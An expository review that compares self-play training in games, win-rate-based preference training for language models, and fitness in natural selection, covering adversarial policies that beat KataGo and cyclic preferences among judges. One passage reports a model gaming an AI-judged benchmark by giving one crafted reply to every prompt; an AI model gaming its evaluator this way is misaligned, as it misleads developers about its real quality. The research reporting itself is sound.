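Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, looked more closely at what abilities a policy loses during training. Their game was ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors. Players remembered the last three rounds, and the higher total won. They saved 100 versions of the policy during each training run and played them all against one another. If training always improved the policy, each version would beat all the earlier ones.

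When the policy trained against its newest copy, it learned to beat its immediate predecessor but alternately won and lost against older versions. When it drew opponents equally from its entire history, it beat most of its earlier versions. When it drew only from the more recent half, it beat the versions in that pool but lost to those that had just dropped out, which shows especially clearly how the pool shapes the policy.

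Keeping old opponents did not by itself prevent cycling or forgetting. One scheme kept the full history but drew recent versions more often, and the policy cycled again. Policy-space response oracles, which weight the stored versions by their equilibrium, still showed a little forgetting. Policies after the 37th version lost to versions 20 to 26, and the problem grew worse as training went on.

Each of these comparisons between versions comes from a single run, although Hernandez and colleagues describe the behaviour as typical of many runs. They estimated each win rate from 30 games, so small differences mean little. When they compared the whole sets of policies the methods produced, the differences nearly vanished. The newest-copy method did as well as the others or better, possibly because it went through rock, paper and scissors early on and so had all three in its set. As in Blotto,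 whether a run looks successful can depend on whether it is judged by its last policy or by all the policies it produced.

JiangJun, the xiangqi program that Li and colleagues built, is the best comparison here for a board game played at a high level. It uses AlphaZero's search but trains against a library of past policies weighted by their equilibrium. It beat a standard AlphaZero version in 60% of games after 227,000 training steps and in 85% after 726,000. The rise shows that JiangJun was still improving, so the 85% reflects more than the opponent pool.

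Li and colleagues then trained opponents specifically to beat each program. These opponents won 8.41% of their games against JiangJun and 25.53% against the AlphaZero version. An exact copy of either program would score 50% against it, counting draws as half a win, so unless draws were very common, the trained opponents were far from the strongest possible. Still, a weakness was harder to find in JiangJun, the program with the broader pool.

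### Who plays whom in StarCraft

Training can also vary the opponents by changing which policies play each other while all of them are still learning. *Pick Your Battles* (Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) did this with groups of four StarCraft policies. All the groups used the same network design and initial training, and three billion learning steps. Afterwards, each policy played a fixed set of test opponents with prepared strategies. The table gives the average win rate of each group's best policy and the share of the game's unit types that the group as a whole regularly built.

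| Opponents during training | Best policy's win rate | Unit types built |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone in the group | 47% | 89% |
| A cycle of three, plus one policy that plays them all | 46% | 74% |
| Each policy's own earlier version | 44% | 53% |
| Rivals in the equilibrium that the policy already beats | 43% | 63% |
| The next policy in a cycle of four | 30% | 74% |

The best and worst arrangements of opponents differed by 17 points, but the other four were within 4 points of one another, even though they produced groups with very different ranges of units. A wider range did not predict success, since the four-way cycle used far more unit types than self-play but won much less often.

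Every group faced the same test opponents, so the win rates in the table rank policies by a fixed standard that was not used in training. A worst-case standard would have ranked them all equally, because every group had at least one test opponent that none of its members ever beat.

In a simpler game based on rock-paper-scissors, Garnelo and colleagues plotted how the policies changed. When every policy played every other, the policies tended to bunch together and move around the three strategies as a group. When the matchups formed a cycle, the policies more often spread out, so that at least one policy covered each strategy. Garnelo and colleagues conclude that in systems with several learners "there is no longer a fixed objective", although all of their policies were rewarded by the same game. Their results support this if "objective" means what each policy is training to beat. The StarCraft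 scores suggest that the practical effect can still be small.

DeepMind assigned opponents more deliberately when it trained its StarCraft program, AlphaStar, in a league. Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of policy in this league. Main agents play one another and the library of past players, and the best of them becomes the finished program. Main exploiters play only the main agents, to find their weaknesses. League exploiters play the whole library to find weaknesses that all its players share. Exploiters join the library once they win often enough, and a main exploiter then starts again from an earlier state.

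A main exploiter only has to play well against the main agents, so it can succeed with a plan that most other players would defeat. Two policies that are both trained to win can therefore need quite different skills. Besides facing different opponents, the main agents also received an extra input meant to vary their play.

According to DeepMind (2019), the league ran automatically, starting with agents trained on records of human games. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that the finished program ranked above 99.8% of the game's officially ranked players. The ranking shows that the whole system worked, but not how much of its strength came from the exploiters.

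*TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to rebuild AlphaStar's method. Choosing past opponents according to how the agent had fared against them was enough for it to beat its earlier versions consistently. The developers still wanted more varied opponents, because an agent can beat all its earlier versions and be unprepared for a style that none of them used. They also infer from AlphaStar's design that exploiters which restart from imitation of humans can catch up with a main agent within one training period. If so, even a long-trained main agent remained vulnerable to a much less experienced opponent.

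### When a superhuman Go program loses

KataGo, a freely available Go program, is a clear example of a policy that does well against its own training opponents and badly against some others. It learned mainly through self-play and plays better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained specifically to defeat it. One won all 1,048 of its games against a KataGo network that hardly searched ahead, and 973 out of 1,000 against the same network when it searched 4,096 positions per move.

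KataGo won fewer than 3% of the games in that second match, so its exploitability at that setting was at least 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5. Self-play had made it extremely strong against people and other programs without bringing it near an equilibrium.

These defeats also complicate the spinning-top picture, because a game can have few cycles among ordinary players and still allow a specialist to defeat the best of them. Czarnecki and colleagues found small clusters near the top of their sample, but no player in it had trained solely to beat one strong opponent. They acknowledged that large projects had run into similar trouble, and that people had found ways to beat OpenAI Five, a strong program for the team game Dota 2.

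KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such games to its training. This worked against the original opponent, which then won only 118 of 2,000 games against an updated network with minimal search, and none of 400 when the network searched 600 positions per move. But after more training, the opponent beat the updated networks too, using a variation of the same plan in a different part of the board.

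*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new opponent won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even though KataGo had by then trained on examples from several more of these opponents. KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move, 16 times as many as in the match it lost by 973 games to 27. The extra training probably made successful attacks harder to find, but it did not remove the weakness at the scale tried.

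KataGo almost never loses to a human, but it lost almost every game to this opponent because its self-play training had rarely included positions of that kind. If the reward rule is the objective, KataGo's objective in all of these games was to win, and it was not good enough. That is a fair description, but it does not explain the difference in results. In response, the developer changed what KataGo trained on but kept the reward for winning.

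KataGo failed by the standard of the equilibrium view, but the repairs looked more like a sequence of objectives, each set by the attacks known at the time. Each round prepared KataGo for those attacks, and then somebody found another.

### Programs that evolve against their predecessors

The Go results show that two policies trained under the same rule can end up far apart if one trains against every opponent in its own history and the other trains against a single victim. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training runs with different but similarly varied histories also end up far apart. It used Core War, a 1984 game in which small computer programs compete for control of a shared memory.

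The programs, known as warriors, take turns executing one instruction each. Any warrior can overwrite any part of the memory, including another warrior's code, and a warrior that reaches an invalid instruction crashes. A battle between N warriors has N points, spread evenly over its length, and the warriors still running at each moment share that moment's points equally. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it gets half a point and the survivor gets one and a half. As long as at least one warrior survives, the average score is one point per warrior however good they all are, much as the average win rate in a pool is always 50%.

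Each run starts with one warrior, *w*₀. In round *t*, the method looks for the new warrior *w* with the highest average score

Fitness(*w*; {*w*₀, …, *w*ₜ₋₁}),

which is its score in a battle with all the earlier winners at once. A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, proposes changes to the code. The search keeps the best warrior of each of many behavioural types, so that one early success does not crowd out everything else. The scoring function never changes, but the list of opponents after the semicolon gains a member every round.

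Kumar and colleagues first kept both the rule and the opponent fixed, so the objective never changed during a search. They ran 294 separate searches, each for a warrior that could beat one particular human-written opponent. Of the human-written warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But the searches produced narrow specialists, and a typical evolved warrior could beat or tie with only 27.9% of the human-written ones.

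*SPIRAL* (2025) compares self-play with fixed opponents for language models trained on zero-sum games. According to its title, self-play encourages reasoning. Reasoning is a separate standard from winning the games, so a gain in it would show that changing opponents can teach more widely useful skills. Such a gain would not by itself show whether different sequences of opponents lead to the same policy.

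In the main Core War experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran the full process from 96 human-written starting warriors and varied how many past winners each new warrior had to face, from only the latest to the last ten. They then tested the winners one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors that had not served as training opponents. Winners from later rounds beat or tied with a larger share of these, however many past winners they had trained against. One of the better warriors beat 80% and beat or tied with nearly 85%.

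Training against the last ten winners instead of only the latest one reduced the number of three-way cycles among winners by 77%. This agrees with the experiments on rock-paper-scissors, although here even training against only the latest winner produced improvement. One reason may be that every search could start from all the previous winners, so a run that faced only its latest opponent could still build on its old warriors. A single network that overwrites its own parameters has no earlier versions to build on.

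Kumar and colleagues also compared the 96 runs with one another, describing each warrior's behaviour by its score against each human-written warrior. Over the rounds, the warriors' behaviour became more alike across runs, even though each run had started from a different warrior and built up a different set of opponents. Their source code did not become more alike.

The runs converged despite having 96 different histories, which is evidence that the objective did not depend strongly on the particular opponents. If it had, we would expect those histories to lead the runs in different directions, or at least not closer together. Kumar and colleagues describe the method as adapting to "a changing objective", which is correct in the second sense of the word, but the changing objectives seem to have favoured many of the same abilities.

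The behaviour of each run also changed more slowly in later rounds, but this is weaker evidence. When the pool keeps every past opponent, the newest one makes up half of it in round two and a tenth in round ten. Successive rounds therefore become more alike, so a run's behaviour would change more slowly even if it were developing differently from all the others.

The convergence between runs has no such simple explanation, but it was weak. Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs, and it did not appear in every run. If the trend they fitted continued, complete convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds. Some of the observed convergence may follow from strength alone, since two warriors that beat nearly every opponent must have similar lists of scores, even if they fight very differently.

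The shared language model is another possible cause, because it may tend to produce certain designs whatever the opponents are. If it were simply rewriting every warrior towards one program, the source code should have converged too. The lack of such convergence is some evidence against this explanation, but the comparison relied on a numerical summary of the source code, which could miss a common design written in different ways. Repeating the experiment with several unrelated language models would be a better test.

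Even strong convergence would not show that the runs were approaching an equilibrium. Kumar and colleagues measured success by the share of human-written warriors that each winner could handle, and a warrior can score well on this measure while always losing to one unusual opponent. Training battles also involved many warriors at once, and the guarantees for two-player zero-sum games do not hold in that setting. The results are consistent with a standard of general competence that depends more on the game than on any one pool of opponents, but they do not establish what that standard is.

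The 96 histories were also less varied than they might appear, because only the first opponent differed by design and the same search method produced all the others. A pool of opponents built to expose one particular weakness, like those that defeated KataGo, might have led to a different kind of warrior.

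## Win rate as a reward for language models: a fixed rival or oneself

In Go and Core War, the rules determine who wins. Developers also train language models on win rates, but a person or another model has to judge which of two answers is better. As long as the judge stays the same, so does the reward rule. Developers must also choose the model's opponent, which can be a fixed reference model or the model's own latest version, and the two choices lead to different kinds of objective.

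### One judge and two kinds of opponent

A language model is a policy that assigns a probability π(*y*) to each possible answer *y* to a prompt. Let P(*y* ≻ *y′*) be the probability that the judge prefers *y* to *y′*. If policies π and π′ each supply one answer, P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that the judge prefers π's answer, which makes it π's win rate. (Training averages this over many prompts, but one is enough to show the difference.)

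Against a fixed reference model μ, each answer has a set chance of winning, P(*y* ≻ μ), and training aims for

max over π of P(π ≻ μ) = max over π of [Σ π(*y*) · P(*y* ≻ μ)].

Win rate against a fixed rival is an ordinary reward with one highest value. A policy reaches that value by always giving the answer most likely to win, and that answer stays the best however much the policy changes.

Against its own current version πₜ, the model tries to raise P(π ≻ πₜ), so an answer's score can change whenever the model does. As in games, training can come to rest only at an equilibrium, which solves

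max over π of [min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)].

Suppose three people rank a short answer, a detailed one and a friendly one from best to worst. The first person's ranking is friendly, short, detailed. The second's is detailed, friendly, short, and the third's is short, detailed, friendly. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer short to detailed, two prefer detailed to friendly, and two prefer friendly to short. If the judge is one of these people picked at random, the answers have the following win rates.

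| Reference model's answers | Short | Detailed | Friendly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always short | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| Always detailed | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| Always friendly | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| 30% short, 50% detailed, 20% friendly | 55% | 48% | 47% |
| One third each | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The best answer depends on the reference. Against the mixed reference in the fourth row, a model that maximises its win rate will give only short answers, although two of the three people prefer a friendly answer to a short one. In self-play, a model that always switches to the best reply goes from short to friendly to detailed and back to short. The equilibrium is the even mixture in the last row, which no answer beats. A language model samples its answers, so in principle a single network can play this mixture.

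### Training without a single score

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins by fitting a reward model to people's comparisons of answers. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines the chance that one answer beats the other, using the same S-shaped curve as Elo ratings. In work on language models this is called the Bradley–Terry model, and it cannot represent the three people's preferences because they form a cycle.

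Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed learning the pairwise preferences directly and training towards their equilibrium. They also proved that, with enough data, a reward model's fitted scores reproduce each answer's average win rate against the answers in the data, so the highest-scoring answer is the one that does best against that collection. An RLHF reward therefore also measures success against an opponent, which the developers chose when they collected the comparisons.

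A single score can also make the result depend heavily on small differences in the sizes of groups. Suppose that people like the first person make up 34% of the public and the other two types 33% each. If the data cover the three answers equally, the friendly answer gets the highest score, and a model that maximises the score gives only that answer. If one percentage point moves from the first type to the second, the model gives only the detailed answer. The equilibrium hardly changes, from 32% short, 34% detailed and 34% friendly to 34% short, 34% detailed and 32% friendly. Munos and colleagues make this point with a similar example, and argue that the mixture better reflects a divided public.

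Their algorithm, Nash-MD, penalises the model for moving far from its starting version, which makes the equilibrium unique. The model plays against a blend of its current and starting versions. For policies small enough to write as a table, they prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, turned the same game into a simple reward. The learner makes several attempts at a task, and the judge compares them in pairs. Each attempt's reward is the fraction of the others it beats, so an attempt that beats three of four others earns 0.75. Earlier methods trained two policies against each other, but Swamy and colleagues prove that one is enough. Because the game is symmetric, two copies of the learner that start from the same policy would make the same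 updates and stay identical. The average of the policies over training approaches equilibrium, as with other no-regret methods.

The experiments used simulated control tasks, not language. When groups of judges whose preferences formed a cycle were combined, self-play consistently found the mixture, whereas training on a reward model always produced a policy that made a single choice.

### Win rate as the only measure

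Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that all learning from preferences should be understood through win rate. They set two requirements for any measure of a model that relies on pairwise comparisons alone. When the prompt and both answers are fixed, the measure must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. Over many prompts and answers, it must weight each comparison by how often it occurs. They prove that the only measures that meet both requirements have the form

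average of *h*(P(*y* ≻ *y′*)),

where *y* comes from the model, *y′* comes from its opponent and *h* is any increasing function. If *h* leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

The theorem narrows the choice of objective but does not settle it, because someone must still choose the opponent. Zhang and Ranganath treat training against a fixed opponent and training against one that also improves as separate families of methods. They prove that if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, the same policy is best against every fixed opponent, whatever *h* is. Both families then have the same best policy, as in a rating game.

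Even then, maximising the average score can differ from maximising the win rate if the model can't adopt every policy. In an example from Munos and colleagues, a poor answer has a score of 0, a middling one ln 2 (about 0.69) and a good one ln 9 (about 2.20). Suppose the model can give the good answer only if it gives the poor one twice as often. That mixture averages 0.73, which is more than the middling answer's score, but the middling answer beats it in 50 of 99 comparisons. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model can restrict training in roughly this way.

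Zhang and Ranganath's experiments suggest that such differences may matter less than how well training works. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two sets of preference data, varying the strength of the penalty, the source of the preference estimates and *h*. No choice of *h* was best in every setting, and training with the same judge used in the final test did not reliably help. The final win rate depended more on how far each run had reduced its training loss. The experiments measured win rate against the original model, so they do not show whether self-play would have done better.

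### How often preferences form cycles

If cycles are rare, the two kinds of opponent should usually favour similar answers. Cycles can be rare despite a theorem in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) that, under a model of random preferences, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. The proof divides the answers into separate small groups, each with the same chance of containing a cycle. If that chance were 5%, the probability that a hundred groups contained no cycles at all would be only 0.6%, but on average 95 of the groups would contain none.

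Evidence from people is limited. *TASTE* (2026) collected designers' preferences about AI-generated graphics on nine criteria. Cycles were no more common on any criterion than random rankings would produce, and they were less common than chance overall. Factions with opposed tastes, like the three people in the example, would have produced more cycles than chance. The designers seem instead to have loosely agreed on an order, with a good deal of individual variation.

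*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had two OpenAI models compare answers from groups of three chatbots. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested model judges on long answers to questions, and *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a judging model called JEV on every pair of 80 responses from a political science study.

| Judge | Source | Inconsistent trios |
|---|---|---:|
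| JEV | *JEV versus LLMs* | 0.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-4o | *LFQA-HP-1M* | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | *LFQA-HP-1M* | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | *LFQA-HP-1M* | 15.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 20.9–22.9% |

The tests differ too much to rank the judges exactly. A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of trios, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to chance. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), which reviews this literature, also finds that weaker judges are less consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model's choices can mix several consistent orderings, much as the random judge in the example mixes those of three people. This may explain some cycles better than error does.

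The choice of reference can matter even without cycles. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all prompts, they found no cycles among 20 chatbots, but the chatbots' ranking still changed depending on which one they used as the fixed opponent. The ranking also depends on the fixed opponent in the acyclic game with K, L and M.

JEV's results allow a rough estimate of how common this is. If A beats B and B beats C, *strong stochastic transitivity* requires A to beat C by at least the larger of those two margins. If this holds for every trio, no choice of reference can reverse a ranking. It held in only 80% of the trios that *JEV versus LLMs* tested, although the weaker requirement that A beat C at all held in 98%. Counting only cycles would therefore miss nearly all of the failures. Some of the failures could be noise in JEV's probabilities.

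Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, applied Balduzzi and colleagues' decomposition to preferences between answers. Adding a cyclic part to an ordinary reward model improved a small model's result on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by a modest 1.23%.

### Does self-play beat a fixed reference?

Munos and colleagues trained summarisation models against several kinds of opponent and used PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, to compare their summaries. Each figure below is the win rate of the model in that row.

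| Training method | Against the starting model | Against the model trained on a fixed opponent | Against the self-play model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed opponent (the starting model) | 94.3% | 50% | 21.1% |
| Self-play | 98.3% | 78.9% | 50% |
| Nash-MD, with one eighth of the blend from the starting model | 98.2% | 83.7% | 59.2% |
| RLHF with a reward model | 99.0% | 85.2% | 51.1% |

The first column is surprising because the model trained by self-play beat the starting model more often than the model trained specifically to do so did. With perfect training and the same judge throughout, this could happen only if the penalty for moving away from the starting model limited the second model. One possible reason is that a much weaker opponent gives a model little to learn from, as in rating games. The final test also used a different judge from the one used in training.

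Self-play did better here than training against this particular fixed opponent, and about as well as RLHF. Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods, and they caution that the experiment was not meant to show that any of them is superior.

Later methods often combine the two kinds of opponent. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization. In theory, this method rewards each answer by its win rate against the model's current answers, and each round produces a model that beats the previous one. Over three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%.

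But the practical version also includes an answer from a fixed teacher, GPT-4o, among the candidates for each prompt. In separate runs, removing the teacher's answers, removing comparisons saved from earlier rounds, and keeping only the pairs the teacher won each lowered the score by 6 to 10 points. The model apparently benefits from a strong fixed rival and from old comparisons, much as game programs benefit from old opponents, provided it can also learn from the cases where it beats the teacher. Tsai and colleagues ran each version only once, and GPT-4o was the teacher, the opponent and the final judge.

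### Rewarding the judge's mistakes

The rules of chess determine who won, but a language model's win rate depends on a judge that can be wrong, and training rewards whatever the judge prefers. Tsai and colleagues cite a case from Zheng and co-authors in which a model that gave the same specially written reply to every prompt scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used test with a model as judge. Always giving this reply is close to the best possible policy against that test's fixed opponent. Self-play doesn't prevent the problem, because if the judge prefers such a reply to every alternative, always giving it is an equilibrium. Tsai and colleagues also cite evidence that judges favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge, most strongly when the judge itself produced the data, as GPT-4o did in their own experiment.

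Self-play may make some errors more damaging, because it compares answers of similar quality. GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the three chatbots were close in quality. When JEV gave its preferred option a probability below 50%, swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 37% of cases, but it never did so when that probability was above 95%. *S-SPPO* (2026) identifies a related failure, in which self-play degrades a model by training it on the judge's confident preference between two answers that mean the same thing. The paper proposes neutralising the training signal from such pairs.

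Developers can also replace a faulty judge, or refit it as the model's answers change. Munos and colleagues point out that each new round of RLHF requires a new reward model, because the old one reflects earlier answers. Huang and colleagues change the judge deliberately, starting with the part of the preferences that a single score explains and adding the cyclic part later. If the reward rule is the objective, each of these changes gives the model a new objective, even though the developers want answers that people prefer throughout.

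## Whether natural selection passes the same tests

People choose the reward rule for a game program or a language model, and they can look it up afterwards. Nobody chose a rule for natural selection, but "leave descendants" looks a lot like "win", because the best way to do either depends on who else is competing. If a constant reward for winning gives self-play a single objective, constant selection for leaving descendants should give evolution one too, unless the two differ in a relevant way.

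Each of the three views of the objective gives a test. The table applies these tests to a two-player game that counts only wins and to natural selection.

| Test | Two-player game | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|
| Is the scoring rule fixed? | Yes, until a designer edits it | Yes, if the score is descendants; no, if it is a trait such as colour |
| Is there one ranking across populations? | Only in some games, such as rating games | Only under special conditions |
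| Is there a standard of success that doesn't depend on the population? | Yes, exploitability | Not in general |

### Toxins and a reversed reward

In the comments on Sotala's essay, the commenter leogao raised AlphaGo and compared winning at Go to surviving and reproducing. Sotala replied that the winner has more territory on every winning board. This doesn't distinguish Go from natural selection, because leogao had already pointed out a natural equivalent, that organisms that succeed at reproducing always have a lot of children.

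Sotala also likened the reversal of selection in the toxin-making bacteria to rewarding AlphaGo first for winning and then for losing. The equivalent in nature would be a period in which types became more common because they left fewer descendants. Chance can make a less fertile type more common for a while, but selection cannot, because a type spreads by leaving more descendants than its rivals.

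The reversal in the bacteria is a change in which trait does best under the same score. Suppose that, in a well-stirred flask, sensitive bacteria (with neither toxin nor antidote) grow at a rate of 1 an hour, resistant ones (with only the antidote) at 0.95, and toxin-makers (with both) at 0.9. Suppose also that the toxin lowers the sensitive strain's rate to 1 − 0.3*p*, where *p* is the toxin-makers' share of the population. Carrying the antidote then reduces net growth while *p* is below one sixth and increases it above that. The score is net growth throughout, just as the score in rock-paper-scissors is winning, whether rock or paper is the better throw.

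In this flask, making the toxin is never an advantage, because the resistant strain benefits from the same killing and grows faster. *Spatial structure*, a review of research on microbial communities, explains that toxin-makers rarely thrive at low density in well-mixed surroundings. The textbook account, in which rare toxin-makers do well, applies on a surface or in a film of bacteria, where the toxin stays close to its maker and kills the neighbours, and the maker's offspring take over the space. Which trait does best therefore depends on where the bacteria live as well as on which other strains are present.

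The full cycle may also fail to appear. In *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* (2023), Kuhn, Junier and colleagues grew the three types of *E. coli* together for two weeks in small chambers, with three growth media and two rates of flow. They first checked that the strains met the conditions for rock-paper-scissors. The sensitive strain grew fastest, the resistant one next and the toxin-maker slowest, and the toxin killed sensitive cells. Yet they saw no clear cycles. In the medium richest in amino acids, which toxin production requires, toxin-makers made up more than 80% of the population from the second day on. In the poorest medium, they never exceeded 10%. There, the sensitive strain dominated when fast flow washed the toxin away, and the resistant strain dominated when the flow was slow. Their simulations suggest that the toxin may have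 spread too quickly for cycles to form.

The experiment is consistent with Sotala's underlying point, since the favoured type changed with conditions. But it makes the comparison with a reversed reward seem weaker, because changing the medium or flow altered which strain did best without changing how the strains accumulated descendants.

### Moths, birds and breeders

Sotala could still say that selection always targeted the traits themselves, not descendants. He argued for this by imagining a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths, of which 36 carry two copies of a gene variant for pale colour, 48 carry one copy and 16 carry none. All of the first group look pale enough to breed, as do three quarters of the second and half of the third. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the pale variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark one from 80 to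 2,600.

By the usual definition, the pale variant has a fitness of 45 and the dark one 32.5. The breeder wants pale moths, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly the breeding favours them, so it would be odd to describe the breeder as optimising for fitness. Sotala added that the equations stay the same if birds do the choosing instead.

He is right about the equations, and the history of the idea supports him too. *Algorithmic Biology of Evolution and Ecology* (Kaznatcheev, 2020) recounts that Darwin began with animal breeding and then realised that the struggle for existence could replace the breeder as selector. The commenter's objection was about the order of cause and effect. The breeder first chooses a colour, for any reason or none, and then arranges the moths' surroundings so that moths of that colour leave more offspring. In the wild, the surroundings come first and determine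 which colour is favoured.

Before factories blacken the trees, the breeder and the birds both produce paler moths, so an observer who recorded only those generations could not tell which was doing the selecting. Once the trees are black, the breeder still chooses pale moths, because the preference never depended on the trees. The birds now find pale moths more easily, so dark ones leave more offspring. An observer can distinguish the two kinds of selection only when something else changes and shows which quantity selection continues to follow.

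By this test, AlphaGo is like the wild moths. A designer could have rewarded a particular opening directly, and training would then have strengthened that opening even after every opponent had learned to refute it. AlphaGo's designers rewarded winning, so training strengthened or weakened a tactic depending on whether it won. If we say that moths were selected for paleness and then for darkness, we should also say that AlphaGo was trained for a tactic and then against it. We can defensibly describe both processes by the traits or tactics they favoured at each stage, or both by their fixed criterion, but describing one each way suggests a difference between them that isn't there.

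The moths did not produce the soot, however, so the bacteria, which do produce the toxin, are the closer match for self-play.

Taking descendants as the score still leaves the question of how to count them. Biologists long disagreed about whether evolution maximises *R*₀, the average number of offspring over a lifetime, or *r*, the rate at which a population grows. The two can favour different animals. Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, describe a species that matures at age *x* and from then on produces *x* − 1 young a year, so waiting makes each adult more fertile but risks an early death. If the death rate is 0.1 a year for juveniles and 1 for adults (figures invented for illustration), then

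*R*₀ = (*x* − 1) · e^(−0.1*x*),

which is highest for animals that mature at 11. The growth rate is highest for those that mature at about 5, because their young start breeding sooner.

The age at maturity that evolution favours depends on how crowding acts. If crowding adds the same death rate for everyone, evolution maximises *r* and animals mature at 5. If it kills only juveniles, the favoured age is about 4.6, which maximises neither quantity. Dieckmann and Ferrière attribute the old dispute to leaving out the environment that the population creates. The growth rate of a rare newcomer, or *invasion fitness*, is the criterion in both cases. Natural selection therefore has a fixed scoring rule, but it is more abstract than "checkmate wins", and applying it requires working out the ecology first.

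### Four kinds of fitness maximisation

Ecologists often assume that natural selection maximises fitness, but most population geneticists doubt it. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch traces part of the disagreement to four different claims that share a name.

| Whose fitness | When the population is stable | While it is changing |
|---|---|---|
| The population's average | A population is stable exactly when its average fitness is at a maximum | Selection reliably raises the average |
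| Each individual's | A population is stable exactly when every organism has the best traits available to it | Selection reliably moves the population towards that state |

In a zero-sum game the top row is useless, because the average win rate is always 50%. In nature the average number of seedlings per plant can change, and selection can lower it. Suppose a bush leaves four seedlings when its neighbours are bushes. A mutant with a trunk shades its neighbours and leaves five. Once trees surround them, a bush leaves one seedling and a tree leaves two, since trees shade one another and spend energy on wood. In a mixed population a tree always leaves one more seedling than a bush, so trees take over and the average falls from four to two.

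The trees pass the test of a single ranking, because a tree does better than a bush in every mixture. A population of only trees is also an equilibrium. Selection favors trees throughout, yet the plants end up half as fertile. A falling average is therefore no evidence that the objective changed, just as players in self-play can improve while their average win rate stays constant.

The bottom row fits games better. At an equilibrium, each organism does the best it can given what the others are doing, and Birch considers this the main attraction of thinking about individuals instead of averages. The average is rarely at its maximum there and is sometimes at its minimum. In rock-paper-scissors, one type after another spreads without any lasting improvement, so the claim about change fails for populations for the same reason it fails for self-play.

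Sexual reproduction causes a further problem that self-play does not have, since a program that finds a good policy can copy it. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, and two copies cause anaemia. If everybody carried exactly one copy, they would all have the best available trait, but on average only half of their children would inherit it. A quarter would have no copies, and a quarter would have two. The population settles at a stable mixture in which many people are worse off than they could be.

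### Fisher's theorem

The best-known support for a general law is R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", published in 1930. It states that average fitness increases at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part of the variation that comes from adding up the average effects of single genes. A variance cannot be negative, so the theorem seems to rule out any fall in average fitness, and the bushes and trees seem to contradict it.

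Birch explains how later work, beginning with George Price in 1972, resolved the conflict. The theorem is about only part of the change. In a version for separate generations it reads

partial change in average fitness = σ² / W̄,

where W̄ is the average fitness and σ² the additive genetic variance. The partial change is what would happen if the shares of the gene variants shifted but the average effect of each variant stayed as it was.

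For plants that copy themselves exactly, σ² is the variance in fitness. When half the plants are trees, a tree leaves 3.5 seedlings and a bush 2.5, so the average is 3 and the variance is 0.25. In the next generation, the trees' share rises to about 58%. If each type still left as many seedlings as before, the average would rise by 0.25/3, or about 0.08, as the theorem requires. But the additional trees cast more shade, which lowers both types' fitness by 0.25, so the average falls by about 0.17.

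In self-play terms, Fisher's theorem measures a new policy's gain against a frozen copy of the old one and leaves out the reset that follows. Fisher did set the "progress" of selection against a "deterioration" of the environment, but Dieckmann and Ferrière observe that he does not appear to have been thinking of the population's own effects on the environment. Biologists now see those effects as the main cause of the deterioration.

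Some biologists say the partial change is the part due to natural selection. Birch disagrees, because selection also caused the shade by making the trees more common. Another proposal is that the theorem describes selection acting in a constant environment. That claim is empty for plants like these, because selection can't act without changing the mixture, which is part of the environment. The theorem is true, but it does not identify a quantity that evolution reliably increases.

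Birch suggests looking instead for principles that hold under stated conditions. If an animal's trait is close to the best available, biologists can then infer that the conditions for maximisation were probably met in its past, and look for evidence of that. The theorem of Metz, Mylius and Diekmann has the same conditional form.

### How special the conditions are

*Chaos and Unpredictability in Evolution* (2013) notes that evolution without frequency dependence remains an optimisation process even when many traits change together. Frequency dependence makes a single ranking hard to find. Male side-blotched lizards, for example, have three ways of getting mates. Males that hold large territories do better than males that guard a mate where guarding is common. Guarders do better than "sneakers" where sneaking is common, and sneakers do better than territory-holders where those are common.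 Giving each strategy one fixed score could not predict all three results.

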